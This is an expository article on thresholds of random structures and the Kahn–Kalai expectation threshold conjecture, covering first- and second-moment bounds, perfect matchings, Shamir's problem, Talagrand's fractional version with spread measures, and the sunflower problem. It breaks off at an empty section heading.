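# The Kahn–Kalai expectation threshold conjecture and its proof by Park and Pham

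## Thresholds of random structures and the counting bound

The Kahn–Kalai conjecture, in probability and combinatorics, concerns the point at which a random structure acquires a given property. For example, a random network can be built by including each possible link with the same probability p. The network is almost certainly disconnected when p is small and almost certainly connected when p is large. The threshold for connectedness is the value of p at which the network is connected with probability one half. A short counting argument often gives a lower bound on a threshold. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai conjectured in *Thresholds and expectation thresholds* (2006) that, for any property that adding links cannot destroy, the threshold exceeds the best such bound by at most a logarithmic factor. Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham proved this in 2022.

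The question dates from the start of random graph theory. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. In *On the evolution of random graphs* (1960), Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi added edges at random, one at a time, to a fixed set of vertices and asked what the graph typically looks like at each stage. They found that many properties are almost surely absent up to some stage and almost surely present soon after it.

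### The setting

Let X be a finite set, called the *ground set*. A random subset of X contains each element independently with probability p, called the *density*. In the best-known case, X is the set of all n(n − 1)/2 possible edges between n labelled vertices, and the random subset is the random graph G(n,p).

A property is a collection F of subsets of X. It is *increasing* if every subset of X that contains a member of F is also in F. For graphs, "contains a triangle" and "is connected" are increasing properties because adding an edge preserves them, but "has an odd number of edges" is not. Unless every subset has the property or none does, the probability that the random subset has an increasing property is a polynomial in p that strictly increases from 0 to 1. The *threshold* p_c(F) is the unique density p at which this probability equals 1/2.

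A random graph on three vertices has three possible edges and is connected when at least two of them are present, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. This equals 1/2 at p = 1/2, so p_c = 1/2. For large n, an exact formula usually cannot be found, so one looks for the order of magnitude of p_c as n grows.

Erdős and Rényi used an older and looser definition, which applies to a sequence of properties, one for each n. In terms of densities, a function p₀(n) is a *threshold function* if the probability of the property tends to 0 whenever p/p₀(n) tends to 0, and to 1 whenever p/p₀(n) tends to infinity. Any constant multiple of a threshold function is also a threshold function. Erdős and Rényi proved case by case that such functions exist. Bollobás and Thomason (1987), in *Threshold functions*, proved that every non-trivial increasing property has one, whatever the ground set.

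Their own proof goes through a theorem about families of finite sets, but Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, gives a short modern argument. Take k independent random subsets, each of density p, and merge them. Each element lands in the union with probability at most kp, so the union is no richer than a random subset of density kp. If the larger subset lacks the property, then each of the k pieces must lack it too. Hence

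P(failure at density kp) ≤ P(failure at density p)^k.

Taking p = p_c in the inequality, where the property fails with probability 1/2, shows that at k times the threshold it fails with probability at most 2^(−k). Taking p = p_c/k shows that at 1/k times the threshold it holds with probability at most 1 − 2^(−1/k). For example, the chance of failure at 10p_c is below one in a thousand, and the chance of success at p_c/10 is below 7 per cent. These bounds, which Bollobás and Thomason also obtained for random sets of a fixed size, show that p_c is always a threshold function. We can therefore drop the sequences and speak of a single property on a single finite set.

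### How narrow, and where

The width of the transition depends on the property. If p = c/n, the number of triangles in G(n,p) has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean c³/6 when n is large. The chance of at least one triangle rises from 5 to 95 per cent as p goes from about 0.68/n to about 2.62/n, and this almost fourfold increase does not shrink as n grows. For connectivity, the transition becomes relatively narrower. At p = (log n + c)/n, with log the natural logarithm here and throughout, the chance that the graph is connected tends to exp(−e^(−c)). For a million vertices, this chance rises from 5 to 95 per cent between about 12.7/n and 16.8/n, and the ratio of those two ends tends to 1 as n grows. Perkins calls the first kind of threshold coarse and the second sharp. A large theory explains which properties have which kind, and *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*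 (Friedgut and Kalai, 1996) contains early general results.

The other question is where the transition lies, which is the subject of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. The theorem of Bollobás and Thomason does not help answer it, because their argument takes p_c as given and describes what happens on either side. The argument applies equally well to a threshold at 1/n and to one at 1/√n.

### The first-moment bound

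The cheapest information about the location comes from an average. Let N be the number of structures of some kind, say triangles, inside the random subset. N is a non-negative whole number, so

E[N] = P(N = 1) + 2·P(N = 2) + 3·P(N = 3) + … ≥ P(N = 1) + P(N = 2) + … = P(N ≥ 1).

By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of triangles in a random graph is 0.01, the chance that it contains any triangle is at most 1 per cent. The expected number is easy to find because expectations add even when the events depend on one another. A set S of size |S| lies inside the random subset with probability p^|S|, so the expected number of sets from a list G that lie inside it is the sum of p^|S| over all S in G.

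Suppose a property can hold only if the random subset contains at least one set from the list G. At density p, the probability of the property is then at most the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in G, so any p for which this sum is 1/2 or less is at most p_c. This is the *first-moment bound*. The expectation threshold, named by Kahn and Kalai, is the largest lower bound on p_c that any choice of list gives this way.

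For triangles, the bound is close to the true threshold. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triangles, slightly fewer than n³/6, and each appears with probability p³. The expected number is below 1/2 when p ≤ 1.44/n, so p_c is at least 1.44/n. The Poisson approximation gives a value near 1.61/n.

A small average rules a structure out, but a large average does not guarantee that the structure is likely to appear. Park (2023) illustrates this in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures* with a lottery that pays 10^1000 dollars with probability 10^(−100). The average winnings are 10^900 dollars, but a player will almost certainly win nothing.

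### A graph with a tail

Random graphs contain lotteries of this kind, even for small subgraphs. Let K4 be the complete graph on four vertices, which has six edges, and let H be K4 with an edge added from one of its vertices to a fifth vertex. H has five vertices and seven edges. There are about n⁵/6 possible copies of H on n vertices, so the expected number of copies is about n⁵p⁷/6. If p = n^(−0.7), this is of order n^(5 − 4.9) = n^0.1, which tends to infinity. From the expected count alone, one would predict that H is present.

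A K4 with a tail is almost surely absent, because the graph almost surely contains no K4. The expected number of copies of K4 at the same density is about n⁴p⁶/24, which is of order n^(4 − 4.2) = n^(−0.2) and tends to 0. By the first-moment bound, the probability that a K4 appears also tends to 0.

The expected number of copies of H can exceed 1 even when almost all random graphs contain none. With ten billion vertices and p = n^(−0.7) = 10^(−7), the expected number of K4s is about 1/2,400. In the rare event that one exists, each of its four corners has about a thousand other neighbours, which gives about 4,000 tails and therefore 4,000 copies of H. The expected number of copies is therefore roughly 4,000/2,400, or 1.7. Park works through the same effect with a K4 that lacks one edge, which has its threshold at order n^(−4/5). Attaching a tail leaves the threshold at that order, but the expected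 count of the new graph already becomes large once p passes order n^(−5/6).

We can fix this by counting the part of the graph that is hardest to obtain. Let m be the largest ratio of edges to vertices in any subgraph. The threshold for a fixed graph is of order n^(−1/m). In the example, K4 has ratio 6/4 and the whole of H only 7/5, so H has a threshold of order n^(−2/3), the same as K4. Erdős and Rényi proved this rule in 1960 for "balanced" graphs, in which no subgraph has a higher ratio than the whole, so their result does not cover H. According to Kahn and Kalai, Béla Bollobás proved the general case two decades later.

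### Why a variance settles the small cases

One half of that rule is the first-moment bound applied to the densest part. The other half needs a reason why large expected counts should, this time, be believed, and that reason is the *second-moment method*. If a random count N has mean E[N] and variance Var(N), Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(N = 0) ≤ Var(N)/E[N]².

If the standard deviation of N is small compared with its mean, N is rarely zero. This condition rules out lotteries, which are quantities whose variance is much larger than their squared mean.

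For triangles the variance is manageable because two triangles seldom share an edge. Triangles with no common edge appear independently, so their covariance is zero. Two triangles chosen at random share an edge with probability about 18/n². If they do, the chance that both appear is larger by a factor of 1/p, because together they need five edges instead of six. Multiplying this factor by 18/n² gives 18/(cn) at p = c/n, which is negligible for large n. Hence Var(N) ≈ E[N], and the chance of having no triangle is at most about 6/(n³p³). At p = 10/n this is 0.6 per cent.

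The same argument works for any fixed graph H. Two copies of H can overlap only in a subgraph of H, and each type of overlap contributes to the ratio Var(N)/E[N]² at most a constant divided by the expected count of that subgraph. Since H has finitely many subgraphs, the ratio tends to 0 if all their expected counts tend to infinity, and H is then almost surely present. The densest subgraph determines the threshold because its expected count is the last to become large as the edge probability increases.

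### Perfect matchings and the isolated vertex

The rule fails for structures that grow with n. The standard example is a random graph with n vertices on the left and n on the right, where each of the n² possible edges between the sides is present independently with probability p. A *perfect matching* is a set of n edges that pairs each left-hand vertex with a different right-hand vertex. In *On random matrices*, Erdős and Rényi (1963) studied the problem using an n-by-n table of zeros and ones, where a perfect matching is a choice of n ones with no two in the same row or column.

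There are n! ways to pair the two sides, and each needs n particular edges, so the expected number of perfect matchings is n!·p^n. By Stirling's formula, n! is about √(2πn)·(n/e)^n, so the expected number is about √(2πn)·(np/e)^n. It is tiny for p below e/n, reaches 1 almost exactly at e/n, and grows rapidly above it. For n = 1000 it reaches 1 at p ≈ 0.0027. Counting only part of the structure helped for K4 but does not help here, because at p = e/n the expected number of partial matchings with k edges is above 1 for every k from 1 to n.

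Yet at p = 0.0027 a perfect matching has essentially no chance of existing. Each vertex is isolated with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 0.066. About 130 of the 2,000 vertices are therefore expected to be isolated, and even one rules out a perfect matching. The expected number of isolated vertices, 2n(1 − p)^n, falls to order 1 only near p = (log n)/n. The extra factor of log n arises as in the coupon collector problem, where completing a set of n coupons takes about n log n purchases because the last few take so long to turn up. Here the vertices are the coupons, and each random edge collects one from each side.

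Erdős and Rényi showed that this is also the only obstacle that matters. They proved that at p = (log n + c)/n, the probability of a perfect matching tends to exp(−2e^(−c)), which is also the limiting probability that no vertex is isolated. This limit equals 1/2 when c ≈ 1.06, which gives a threshold near 0.008 for n = 1000. That threshold is 2.9 times the density at which the expected number of perfect matchings reaches 1. The factor is 5.5 for a million vertices on each side and 8 for a billion, growing roughly in proportion to log n.

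Between the two densities, the expected number of perfect matchings is large, but almost every graph has none. In a random bipartite graph with n = 1000 vertices on each side and p = 0.005, the expected number of perfect matchings is about 10^266. The expected number of isolated vertices is about 13, and the chance that there are none is about two in a million. A graph with an isolated vertex has no perfect matching, so the entire average comes from those two graphs in a million.

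### Where the variance stops helping

Erdős and Rényi noticed the enormous mean and remarked that "one can not draw any conclusion from this fact", since the variance is much larger still. The variance can be estimated from the number of edges, F, that two random perfect matchings share. They share one edge on average, whereas two random triangles almost never share any. F is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1, so the matchings share at least one edge about 63 per cent of the time. Each shared edge multiplies the chance that both matchings are present by 1/p, so the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² is the average of (1/p)^F, which is approximately e^(1/p − 1).

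At p = 0.008 and n = 1000 that ratio is e^124, or about 10^54. Chebyshev's inequality then gives no useful bound, because its right-hand side is far above 1. A sharper form of the method, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality P(N ≥ 1) ≥ E[N]²/E[N²], guarantees a perfect matching with probability at least 10^(−54), while the true probability is about one half.

Some of this variance comes from chance variation in the number of edges, and fixing that number in advance removes it. O'Neil (1970), in *Asymptotics in random (0, 1)-matrices*, found that for tables with a prescribed number of ones, the second moment matches the square of the first once there are more than n^(3/2 + ε) ones, for any small constant ε > 0. For n = 1000 that means more than about 32,000 ones, whereas a perfect matching becomes likely at around 8,000. So even with the number of edges fixed, the method works only at densities above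 n^(−1/2), which is far higher than (log n)/n.

Erdős and Rényi found the true threshold by a different method. By a theorem of Frobenius and König, a table has no perfect matching exactly when, for some k, all its ones lie in k rows and n − k − 1 columns. When k = 0, a column is empty, and when k = n − 1, a row is empty. Erdős and Rényi bounded the probability of each remaining case and showed that the sum of these bounds tends to 0. So, with probability tending to 1, only an empty row or column can prevent a perfect matching. The argument is short, but it depends on a criterion specific to matchings in bipartite graphs.

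Other structures that span all the vertices needed their own methods. The expected number of Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed tours through every vertex, becomes large near 1/n, but the threshold is of order (log n)/n. The same is true of perfect matchings. According to Park, the threshold for Hamiltonian cycles was among the biggest open questions of the field in the 1960s, and Lajos Pósa found it only in 1976. In 2008, Anders Johansson, Jeff Kahn and Van Vu found the threshold for a triangle factor, a set of disjoint triangles that covers every vertex. The obstacle there is a vertex that lies in no triangle, and the threshold exceeds the counting bound by a factor of order (log n)^(1/3).

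## What Kahn and Kalai conjectured in 2006

For perfect matchings and triangle factors, the counting bound falls short of the threshold by at most a factor of log n. Kahn and Kalai conjectured that the gap is not much larger for any increasing property. One of the problems they had in mind concerned hypergraphs and had been open for more than 25 years.

### Shamir's problem

A *k-uniform hypergraph* consists of a set of vertices and a collection of *hyperedges*, each a set of k vertices. A graph is the case k = 2. In the random version, each possible hyperedge is present independently with probability p. A perfect matching is a set of hyperedges that together contain every vertex exactly once. For example, suppose 3,000 people must split into 1,000 teams of three, and each possible trio is willing to work together with probability p. Shamir's problem is to determine how large p must be before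 a split into willing trios is likely to exist.

Kahn (2020), in *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem*, reports that Paul Erdős heard the question from Eli Shamir in 1979. When Erdős published it, he said he had no idea what answer to expect.

Isolated vertices again give a lower bound. With n people, each person belongs to about n²/2 possible trios, so the chance that none is willing is about exp(−pn²/2). The expected number of people without a willing trio is n times that, which falls to order 1 near p = 2(log n)/n². For 3,000 people, this is about 8,000 willing trios out of 4.5 billion. For general k, the same calculation gives a density of order n^(1−k)·log n, and by analogy with graphs one would guess that this is the threshold.

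The methods that worked for graphs could not confirm the guess. Erdős and Rényi had relied on a simple criterion for when a bipartite graph has no perfect matching. Nobody expects an equally simple one for trios, because deciding whether a collection of trios contains a perfect matching is NP-complete. The variance of N, the number of perfect matchings, is also too large to help. For 3,000 people at the density above, E[N²]/E[N]² is more than 10^54. When Kahn and Kalai wrote their paper, the best published upper bound for trios, by Jeong Han Kim, was of order n^(−17/9), while the guess was n^(−2)·log n.

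Johansson, Kahn and Vu (2008), in *Factors in random graphs*, proved that the guess is right for every k. Their proof follows the number of perfect matchings as hyperedges disappear. Start with every possible hyperedge present, and delete hyperedges one at a time in random order. If the hyperedge deleted at step i lies in a fraction ξ_i of the perfect matchings that are still intact, then the number left after t steps is the original number times

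(1 − ξ₁)(1 − ξ₂)⋯(1 − ξ_t).

Every perfect matching uses n/k hyperedges, so when M hyperedges remain, the average value of the next ξ is (n/k)/M. In the team example, this is still only 1/8 when 8,000 trios are left. If every ξ_i stays close to its average, the number of perfect matchings stays close enough to its expected value that a very large number survive.

The argument could fail if the surviving perfect matchings came to depend on a few particular hyperedges, since deleting one of those would destroy most of the matchings at once. Johansson and colleagues showed that this is very unlikely as long as the density stays far enough above the guess. The differences between the ξ_i and their averages then add up to a martingale with small steps, which is a random process whose next step is zero on average, whatever has happened so far. By a standard inequality, this martingale is unlikely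 to stray far from its starting value. Most of the proof goes into showing that no hyperedge lies in much more than its share of the surviving matchings. Kahn later proved the sharper result that if one adds random hyperedges one at a time, the hyperedge that covers the last isolated vertex almost surely also completes a perfect matching.

Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, name a second problem that motivated the conjecture. In the mid-1990s Kahn suggested that any given tree on all n vertices appears in the random graph at a density of order (log n)/n, if the number of edges at each vertex stays bounded. Both problems were still open in 2006, when Kahn and Kalai proposed a single statement that would settle them. Richard Montgomery later proved the result for trees, by a difficult argument that has nothing in common with the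 one for hypergraphs.

### Covers and the expectation threshold

Kahn and Kalai considered every *cover* of F, meaning a family G of subsets of X such that every member of F contains at least one set in G. The first-moment bound applies to any such family. At density p, the expected number of sets in G that the random subset contains is the sum of p^|S| over all S in G. The *expectation threshold* q(F) is the largest p at which some cover of F makes this sum at most 1/2.

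At p = q(F), some cover G of F satisfies Σ_{S∈G} p^|S| ≤ 1/2. By the first-moment bound, the property then holds with probability at most 1/2, so q(F) ≤ p_c(F).

For connectedness on three vertices, one can check all the useful covers by hand. Call the possible edges a, b and c, any two of which connect the graph. One cover consists of the three pairs ab, ac and bc. The expected number of these pairs in the random graph is 3p², which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.41. For the cover consisting of the single edge a and the pair bc, the expected number is p + p², which equals 1/2 at p ≈ 0.37. For two single edges it is 2p, which equals 1/2 at p = 0.25. The expectation threshold q is the largest of these three values of p, about 0.41, and the threshold is 0.5.

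The sets in a cover need not have the property themselves. For the K4 with a tail, the copies of the whole graph form one cover and the copies of K4 form another, and the second gives the better bound. In *Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, Filmus (2022) describes choosing a cover as replacing F with a property that F implies, adding up p^|S| over the smallest sets that have the new property, and keeping the replacement that gives the lowest total.

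### The conjecture and its two forms

Kahn and Kalai conjectured that there is a constant K, the same for every finite set X and every increasing property F (other than the two trivial ones), such that

p_c(F) ≤ K·q(F)·log|X|.

Park and Pham (2022), in *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, proved a stronger bound, with a smaller number inside the logarithm:

p_c(F) ≤ K·q(F)·log ℓ(F).

A *minimal member* of F is a set in F that has no proper subset in F, and ℓ(F) is the larger of 2 and the size of the largest minimal member. Without the 2, the bound would fail for a property such as "contains at least one element", whose minimal members have size 1, because log 1 = 0. According to Frankston and colleagues, Michel Talagrand suggested replacing |X| with ℓ(F) in his fractional version of the conjecture.

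For structures that span all the vertices, the two forms typically differ only by a constant factor. For example, the random graph has about n²/2 possible edges and a perfect matching on n vertices has n/2, so log|X| is about twice log ℓ. The difference is larger for small structures such as a triangle, which has three edges. With a million vertices, log|X| is about 27, while log 3 is about 1.1. The original form therefore puts the threshold for a triangle at most at order (log n)/n, whereas the later form gives the correct order, 1/n. Adding irrelevant elements to X also weakens the original bound, because it increases log|X| without changing p_c or q.

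Either form would settle Shamir's problem. The hyperedges at any one vertex form a cover, because a perfect matching has to use one of them. There are about n^(k−1)/(k−1)! of these, so q is at least of order n^(1−k). Kahn and Kalai noted that q is also at most of that order. The conjecture then gives an upper bound of order n^(1−k)·log n on the threshold, the same order as the lower bound from isolated vertices. For triangle factors the conjectured bound is slightly too large, with a factor of log n instead of the correct (log n)^(1/3), but it was still much better than anything known in 2006.

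The conjecture had so many consequences that it was hard to believe. Kahn and Kalai called it extremely strong and wrote that "it would probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is *not* true". They added that it did not seem easy to disprove, and that a counterexample would also be interesting. Quanta Magazine's *Elegant Six-Page Proof Reveals the Emergence of Random Structure* reports that they looked for a counterexample rather than a proof. David Conlon, a mathematician at Caltech, told the magazine that the conjecture had "seemed completely crazy".

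Kahn and Kalai's evidence came mostly from one simple construction. They wrote that several of their conjectures rested, if on anything, on the idea that this example is "about as bad as things get".

### Hitting every block

Let X consist of ℓ blocks of m elements each, and let F be the family of subsets of X with at least one element in each block. The minimal members of F have exactly one element in each block, so their size is ℓ.

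The threshold is easy to calculate. A random subset of density p misses a given block with probability (1 − p)^m, and the blocks are independent, so the property holds with probability (1 − (1 − p)^m)^ℓ. This equals 1/2 when (1 − p)^m = 1 − 2^(−1/ℓ), which is close to (log 2)/ℓ. If m is much larger than log ℓ, it follows that

p_c ≈ log(ℓ/log 2)/m.

The m elements of a single block, taken as one-element sets, form a cover. The sum of p^|S| over the sets S in this cover is mp, which is at most 1/2 when p = 1/(2m), so q is at least 1/(2m).

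An upper bound on q requires considering every cover. Let T be a set formed by picking one element uniformly at random from each block. A fixed set S lies inside T with probability m^(−|S|) if it has at most one element in each block, and with probability 0 otherwise. Let G be any cover. Since T is in F, it always contains at least one set from G, so the expected number of sets from G inside T is at least 1. That expected number is at most the sum of m^(−|S|) over S in G. This sum is therefore at least 1 for every cover, so q is below 1/m.

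With 100 blocks of 1,000 elements, these bounds put q between 0.0005 and 0.001, while the threshold is about 0.005. The family of all minimal members is a better cover than a single block. It has m^ℓ sets, and a random set contains (mp)^ℓ of them on average. This average is 1/2 at p ≈ 0.00099, so q is almost exactly 1/m and the threshold is about five times as large. As ℓ grows, the ratio of the threshold to q grows like log ℓ, so no slower-growing function of ℓ could replace the logarithm in the conjecture.

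Kahn and Kalai chose small blocks, which also make the gap comparable to log|X|. For instance, if a million elements form 62,500 blocks of 16, the threshold is about 0.51, but q is below 1/16. They took the construction from a voting rule by Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial, in which a proposal passes if at least one "tribe" supports it unanimously. The block example uses the reversed rule, in which a proposal passes if every tribe contains at least one supporter.

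Perfect matchings have almost the same structure. The edges at each vertex act as a block, because a perfect matching must contain one of them. But each edge lies at two vertices, so these blocks overlap, and a graph can have an edge in every block without containing a perfect matching.

### Why the claim is strong

The conjecture assumes only that F is increasing. F need not be symmetric or involve a graph, and it may have no shorter description than a list of its members. A ground set of seven elements has more than 2.4 trillion increasing properties. The earlier threshold results all used specific facts about the structure being studied, such as the criterion for bipartite matchings or the fact that two random triangles rarely share an edge.

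The inequality can also be read in the other direction. Suppose that at some density p, the random subset lacks the property at least half the time, for whatever reason. If the conjecture is true, the property has a cover for which the expected number of sets contained in a random subset of density p/(K log ℓ) is at most 1/2. Simple counting is then always enough to show that the property is unlikely to hold at this lower density. The definition of F does not show what the cover looks like, and Kahn and Kalai regarded finding it as the most obvious difficulty.

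Kahn and Kalai suggested a possible approach to a proof, which they called speculative. Let f(p) be the probability that the random subset has the property. For a given value of f(p), f grows most slowly when the property is "contains the fixed set R". In that case f(p) = p^|R|, and R alone is a cover. They conjectured that any property whose probability grows nearly this slowly, to within a factor of order log(1/p), has a cover for which the sum of p^|S| over its sets S is small. They also asked whether every property grows that slowly at some density no more than a factor of order log|X| below its threshold. Together the two statements would imply the main conjecture. They could prove the second only with an arbitrarily small power of |X| in place of the logarithm.

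### The difficulty of bounding q from above

Using the conjecture to bound a threshold from above requires an upper bound on q, which is harder to prove than a lower bound. A single cover is enough to show that q is large, but Tran (2026) writes in *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture* that to show q is small, one "must rule out every cover with small cost". Perkins writes the search for an optimal cover as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each subset of X. For graphs on only ten vertices, X has 45 elements and the program has about 35 trillion variables.

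Conlon told Quanta Magazine that one can generally calculate the expectation threshold in about two lines. The value is easy to guess because, in most examples, a natural cover, such as all the edges at one vertex, is as good as any other up to a constant factor. The difficulty is in proving that no other cover does much better, which takes a separate argument. In the block example, the random set T provided that argument, because no fixed set was too likely to lie inside it. Talagrand's fractional version of the conjecture makes this a general method, and according to Park, every application of the theorem up to 2023 bounded q in this way.

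### The conjecture they started from

Kahn and Kalai's paper also contains a second conjecture, which they described as their starting point. It concerns the property that a random graph contains a copy of a given graph H, where H may grow with n, and it uses only covers that consist of all the copies of a single subgraph of H. The bound from such a cover depends only on the expected number of copies of that subgraph, so the best bound of this kind is much easier to calculate than q. It might also be much lower than q, because it leaves out most covers. Kahn and Kalai conjectured that even this bound is within a logarithmic factor of the threshold, where the logarithm is that of the number of vertices of H. For properties of this type, the second conjecture is therefore stronger than the first, and Park and Pham's theorem does not imply it. Tran proved it for trees and many dense graphs,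 and proved a weaker version with an extra logarithmic factor for graphs in general.

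## Talagrand's fractional version and its proof in 2019

Michel Talagrand's 2010 paper *Are many small sets explicitly small?* set out a fractional version of the conjecture. Frankston and colleagues proved this version in 2019, using a method that other mathematicians had just developed for an old problem about families of finite sets.

### Covers with weights

An ordinary cover either includes a set S or leaves it out. Talagrand instead gave each subset S of X a weight g(S) ≥ 0 and required only that the sets inside any member of F have a total weight of at least 1. At density p, such a weighted cover costs

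Σ g(S)·p^|S|,

where the sum runs over all subsets S of X. The *fractional expectation threshold* q_f(F) is the largest p at which some weighted cover costs at most 1/2.

The property of containing at least 50 of 100 given elements has its threshold near 0.495. An ordinary cover made of single elements needs 51 of them, since otherwise 50 of the omitted elements would form an uncovered member. Its cost is 51p, which reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.01. Giving each of the 100 elements a weight of 1/50 also works, because any 50 of them have total weight 1. The cost is then 2p, which reaches 1/2 at p = 0.25. An ordinary cover can also improve the bound by using larger sets. The family of all 50-element subsets has a cost that reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.26. Talagrand conjectured that weights never improve on the best bound from ordinary covers by more than a constant factor.

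An ordinary cover is a weighted cover in which every weight is 0 or 1, so q(F) ≤ q_f(F). To compare q_f with the threshold, let Y be a random subset of density p and add up the weights of all the sets inside Y. This total is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Y has the property. Hence

P(Y has the property) ≤ E[total weight inside Y] = Σ g(S)·p^|S|.

At p = q_f(F), some choice of weights makes the right-hand side at most 1/2, so q_f(F) ≤ p_c(F). The fractional expectation threshold is therefore a lower bound on the threshold that is at least as good as q. Talagrand's version of the conjecture puts q_f in place of q:

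p_c(F) ≤ K·q_f(F)·log ℓ(F).

*On a problem of M. Talagrand* (2021) describes replacing q with q_f as a linear-programming relaxation of the original conjecture. The relaxed conjecture is weaker, but its proof can use a theorem about linear programs that has no counterpart for ordinary covers.

### From covers to spread measures

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. For a given density p, finding the weighted cover with the smallest sum of g(S)p^|S| is a linear program whose variables are the weights g(S). For each minimal member T of F, one inequality requires the sets inside T to have total weight at least 1. The other members of F then satisfy this requirement automatically.

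Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one variable for each inequality of the first. Here the dual looks for numbers y(T) ≥ 0, one for each minimal member, with the largest possible sum, such that

Σ_{T⊇A} y(T) ≤ p^|A| for every subset A of X.

Any such numbers limit how cheap a weighted cover can be. The sets inside each T have total weight at least 1, so

Σ_T y(T) ≤ Σ_T y(T)·Σ_{S⊆T} g(S) = Σ_S g(S)·Σ_{T⊇S} y(T) ≤ Σ_S g(S)·p^|S|.

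By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice of y and the best choice of g make the two ends equal.

Suppose now that p is greater than q_f(F). Every weighted cover then costs more than 1/2, so some y has a sum greater than 1/2. Dividing y by its sum gives a probability distribution on the minimal members of F and multiplies each value by less than 2. If T is a random minimal member with this distribution, then for every non-empty set A,

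P(A ⊆ T) < 2p^|A| ≤ (2p)^|A|.

A distribution on sets is *a-spread* if a random set drawn from it contains each fixed set A with probability at most a^|A|. If a property has no weighted cover of expected weight at most 1/2 at density p, there is a 2p-spread distribution on its minimal members.

The converse is easier. If there is an a-spread measure on F, the measure's probabilities satisfy the conditions on y at density a and add up to 1. Every weighted cover therefore has expected weight at least 1 at that density, so q_f(F) is less than a.

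Kelly (2026), in *Thresholds for designs via spreadness and refined absorption*, suggests understanding the definition through its two extremes. When A is a single element, the condition means that no element appears with probability above a. When A is a whole member with ℓ elements, it means that no outcome has probability above a^ℓ, so there are at least a^(−ℓ) outcomes. For sets in between, it limits how much more likely the appearance of some elements can make the appearance of others.

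Duality also gives a way to bound q from above without ruling out every cover: find one distribution, as in the block example, and check how spread it is. If the distribution is a-spread, Talagrand's conjecture, now proved, gives p_c(F) ≤ K·a·log ℓ(F).

### The spread of perfect matchings

For the complete bipartite graph with n vertices on each side, the natural distribution to try is the uniform one, which makes all n! perfect matchings equally likely. Kelly shows that this distribution is (e/n)-spread.

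Fix s edges. If two of them share a vertex, no perfect matching contains them all and the probability is 0. Otherwise, they determine the partners of s vertices on each side, and the remaining n − s vertices on each side can pair up in (n − s)! ways. The probability that a random perfect matching contains all s edges is therefore

(n − s)!/n! = 1/[n(n − 1)⋯(n − s + 1)].

The denominator equals s! times the number of ways to choose s things from n. Since s! is at least (s/e)^s and the number of choices is at least (n/s)^s, the denominator is at least (n/e)^s. The probability is thus at most (e/n)^s.

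A single edge has probability 1/n, but the factor of e is needed for large s because the whole matching has probability 1/n!, which is roughly e^n times (1/n)^n. The expected number of perfect matchings also reaches 1 at density e/n.

Therefore q_f is below e/n, and covering by the edges at one vertex gives q ≥ 1/(2n). For n = 1000, both expectation thresholds lie between 0.0005 and 0.0027, while the true threshold is near 0.008. Each minimal member has n edges, so Talagrand's conjecture gives an upper bound of order (log n)/n on the threshold, which is the correct order.

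The same count for perfect matchings of triples on n vertices gives a spread of about 2e²/n². The threshold is therefore at most of order (log n)/n², which settles Shamir's problem for triples. Kelly sets the general case as an exercise, along with the spread calculation for trees of bounded degree.

Frankston and colleagues also showed that any graph H on all n vertices, with at most three edges at each vertex, appears in the random graph at a density of order n^(−1/2)·(log n)^(1/6). Work on this problem goes back at least to Noga Alon and Zoltán Füredi, who proved a bound of order ((log n)/n)^(1/3) in 1992. The new bound has the right order for the worst case, in which H consists of disjoint copies of K4. If no component of H is a K4, the copies of H have a spread smaller than n^(−1/2) by a power of n, which more than offsets the logarithmic factor. An earlier theorem covers the K4 components.

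The spread can be hard to check. A Steiner triple system is a collection of triples of points in which every pair lies in exactly one triple. Frankston and colleagues expected that some distribution on such systems has a spread of order 1/n, but could not prove it. Checking the uniform distribution requires knowing how many systems contain a given partial one, and even the best estimate of the total number of systems had too large an error for this calculation.

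### Sunflowers

The proof came out of the sunflower problem, whose statement does not involve random sets. A *sunflower* with k petals is a collection of k distinct sets in which every two have the same intersection, called the kernel. For example, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,5} form a sunflower with kernel {1,2}, and disjoint sets form one with an empty kernel. Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1960 that any family of more than w!·(k − 1)^w sets with w elements each contains a sunflower with k petals.

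They first pick as many disjoint sets from the family as possible. If there are k, these sets form a sunflower. If there are fewer, the chosen sets have at most (k − 1)w elements between them, and every set in the family contains at least one of these elements. Some element therefore lies in at least a fraction 1/((k − 1)w) of the family. The next step is to keep only the sets that contain this element, delete it from each, and repeat the process with sets of size w − 1. Over all w steps, the family shrinks by a factor of at most (k − 1)^w·w!.

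Erdős and Rado conjectured that c^w sets are enough, where c depends only on k. For almost sixty years, even for three petals, the best bounds grew like w^w, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. In 2019, *Improved bounds for the sunflower lemma*, by Alweiss, Lovett and colleagues, lowered the bound to (C·k³·log w·log log w)^w. After further improvements, the bound is now (Ck·log w)^w, which *Sunflower-Free Uniform Families* (2026) credits to Tolson Bell, Suchakree Chueluecha and Lutz Warnke. When w goes from 100 to 10,000, the base of the power in the 1960 bound grows by a factor of nearly 100, while log w only doubles.

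The sunflower conjecture is still open. *Bounded VC-dimension implies the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture* (2026) proves it for families of bounded VC-dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a family of sets is. A weaker conjecture by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi concerns families of subsets, of any size, of an n-element set. Bucić, He and Lee proved it for every k in *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (2026), showing that a family without a k-petal sunflower has at most 3·(2 − 1/(16k³))^n members. Their proof uses polynomials instead of the random sets that Alweiss and colleagues used.

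### Covering a set in random rounds

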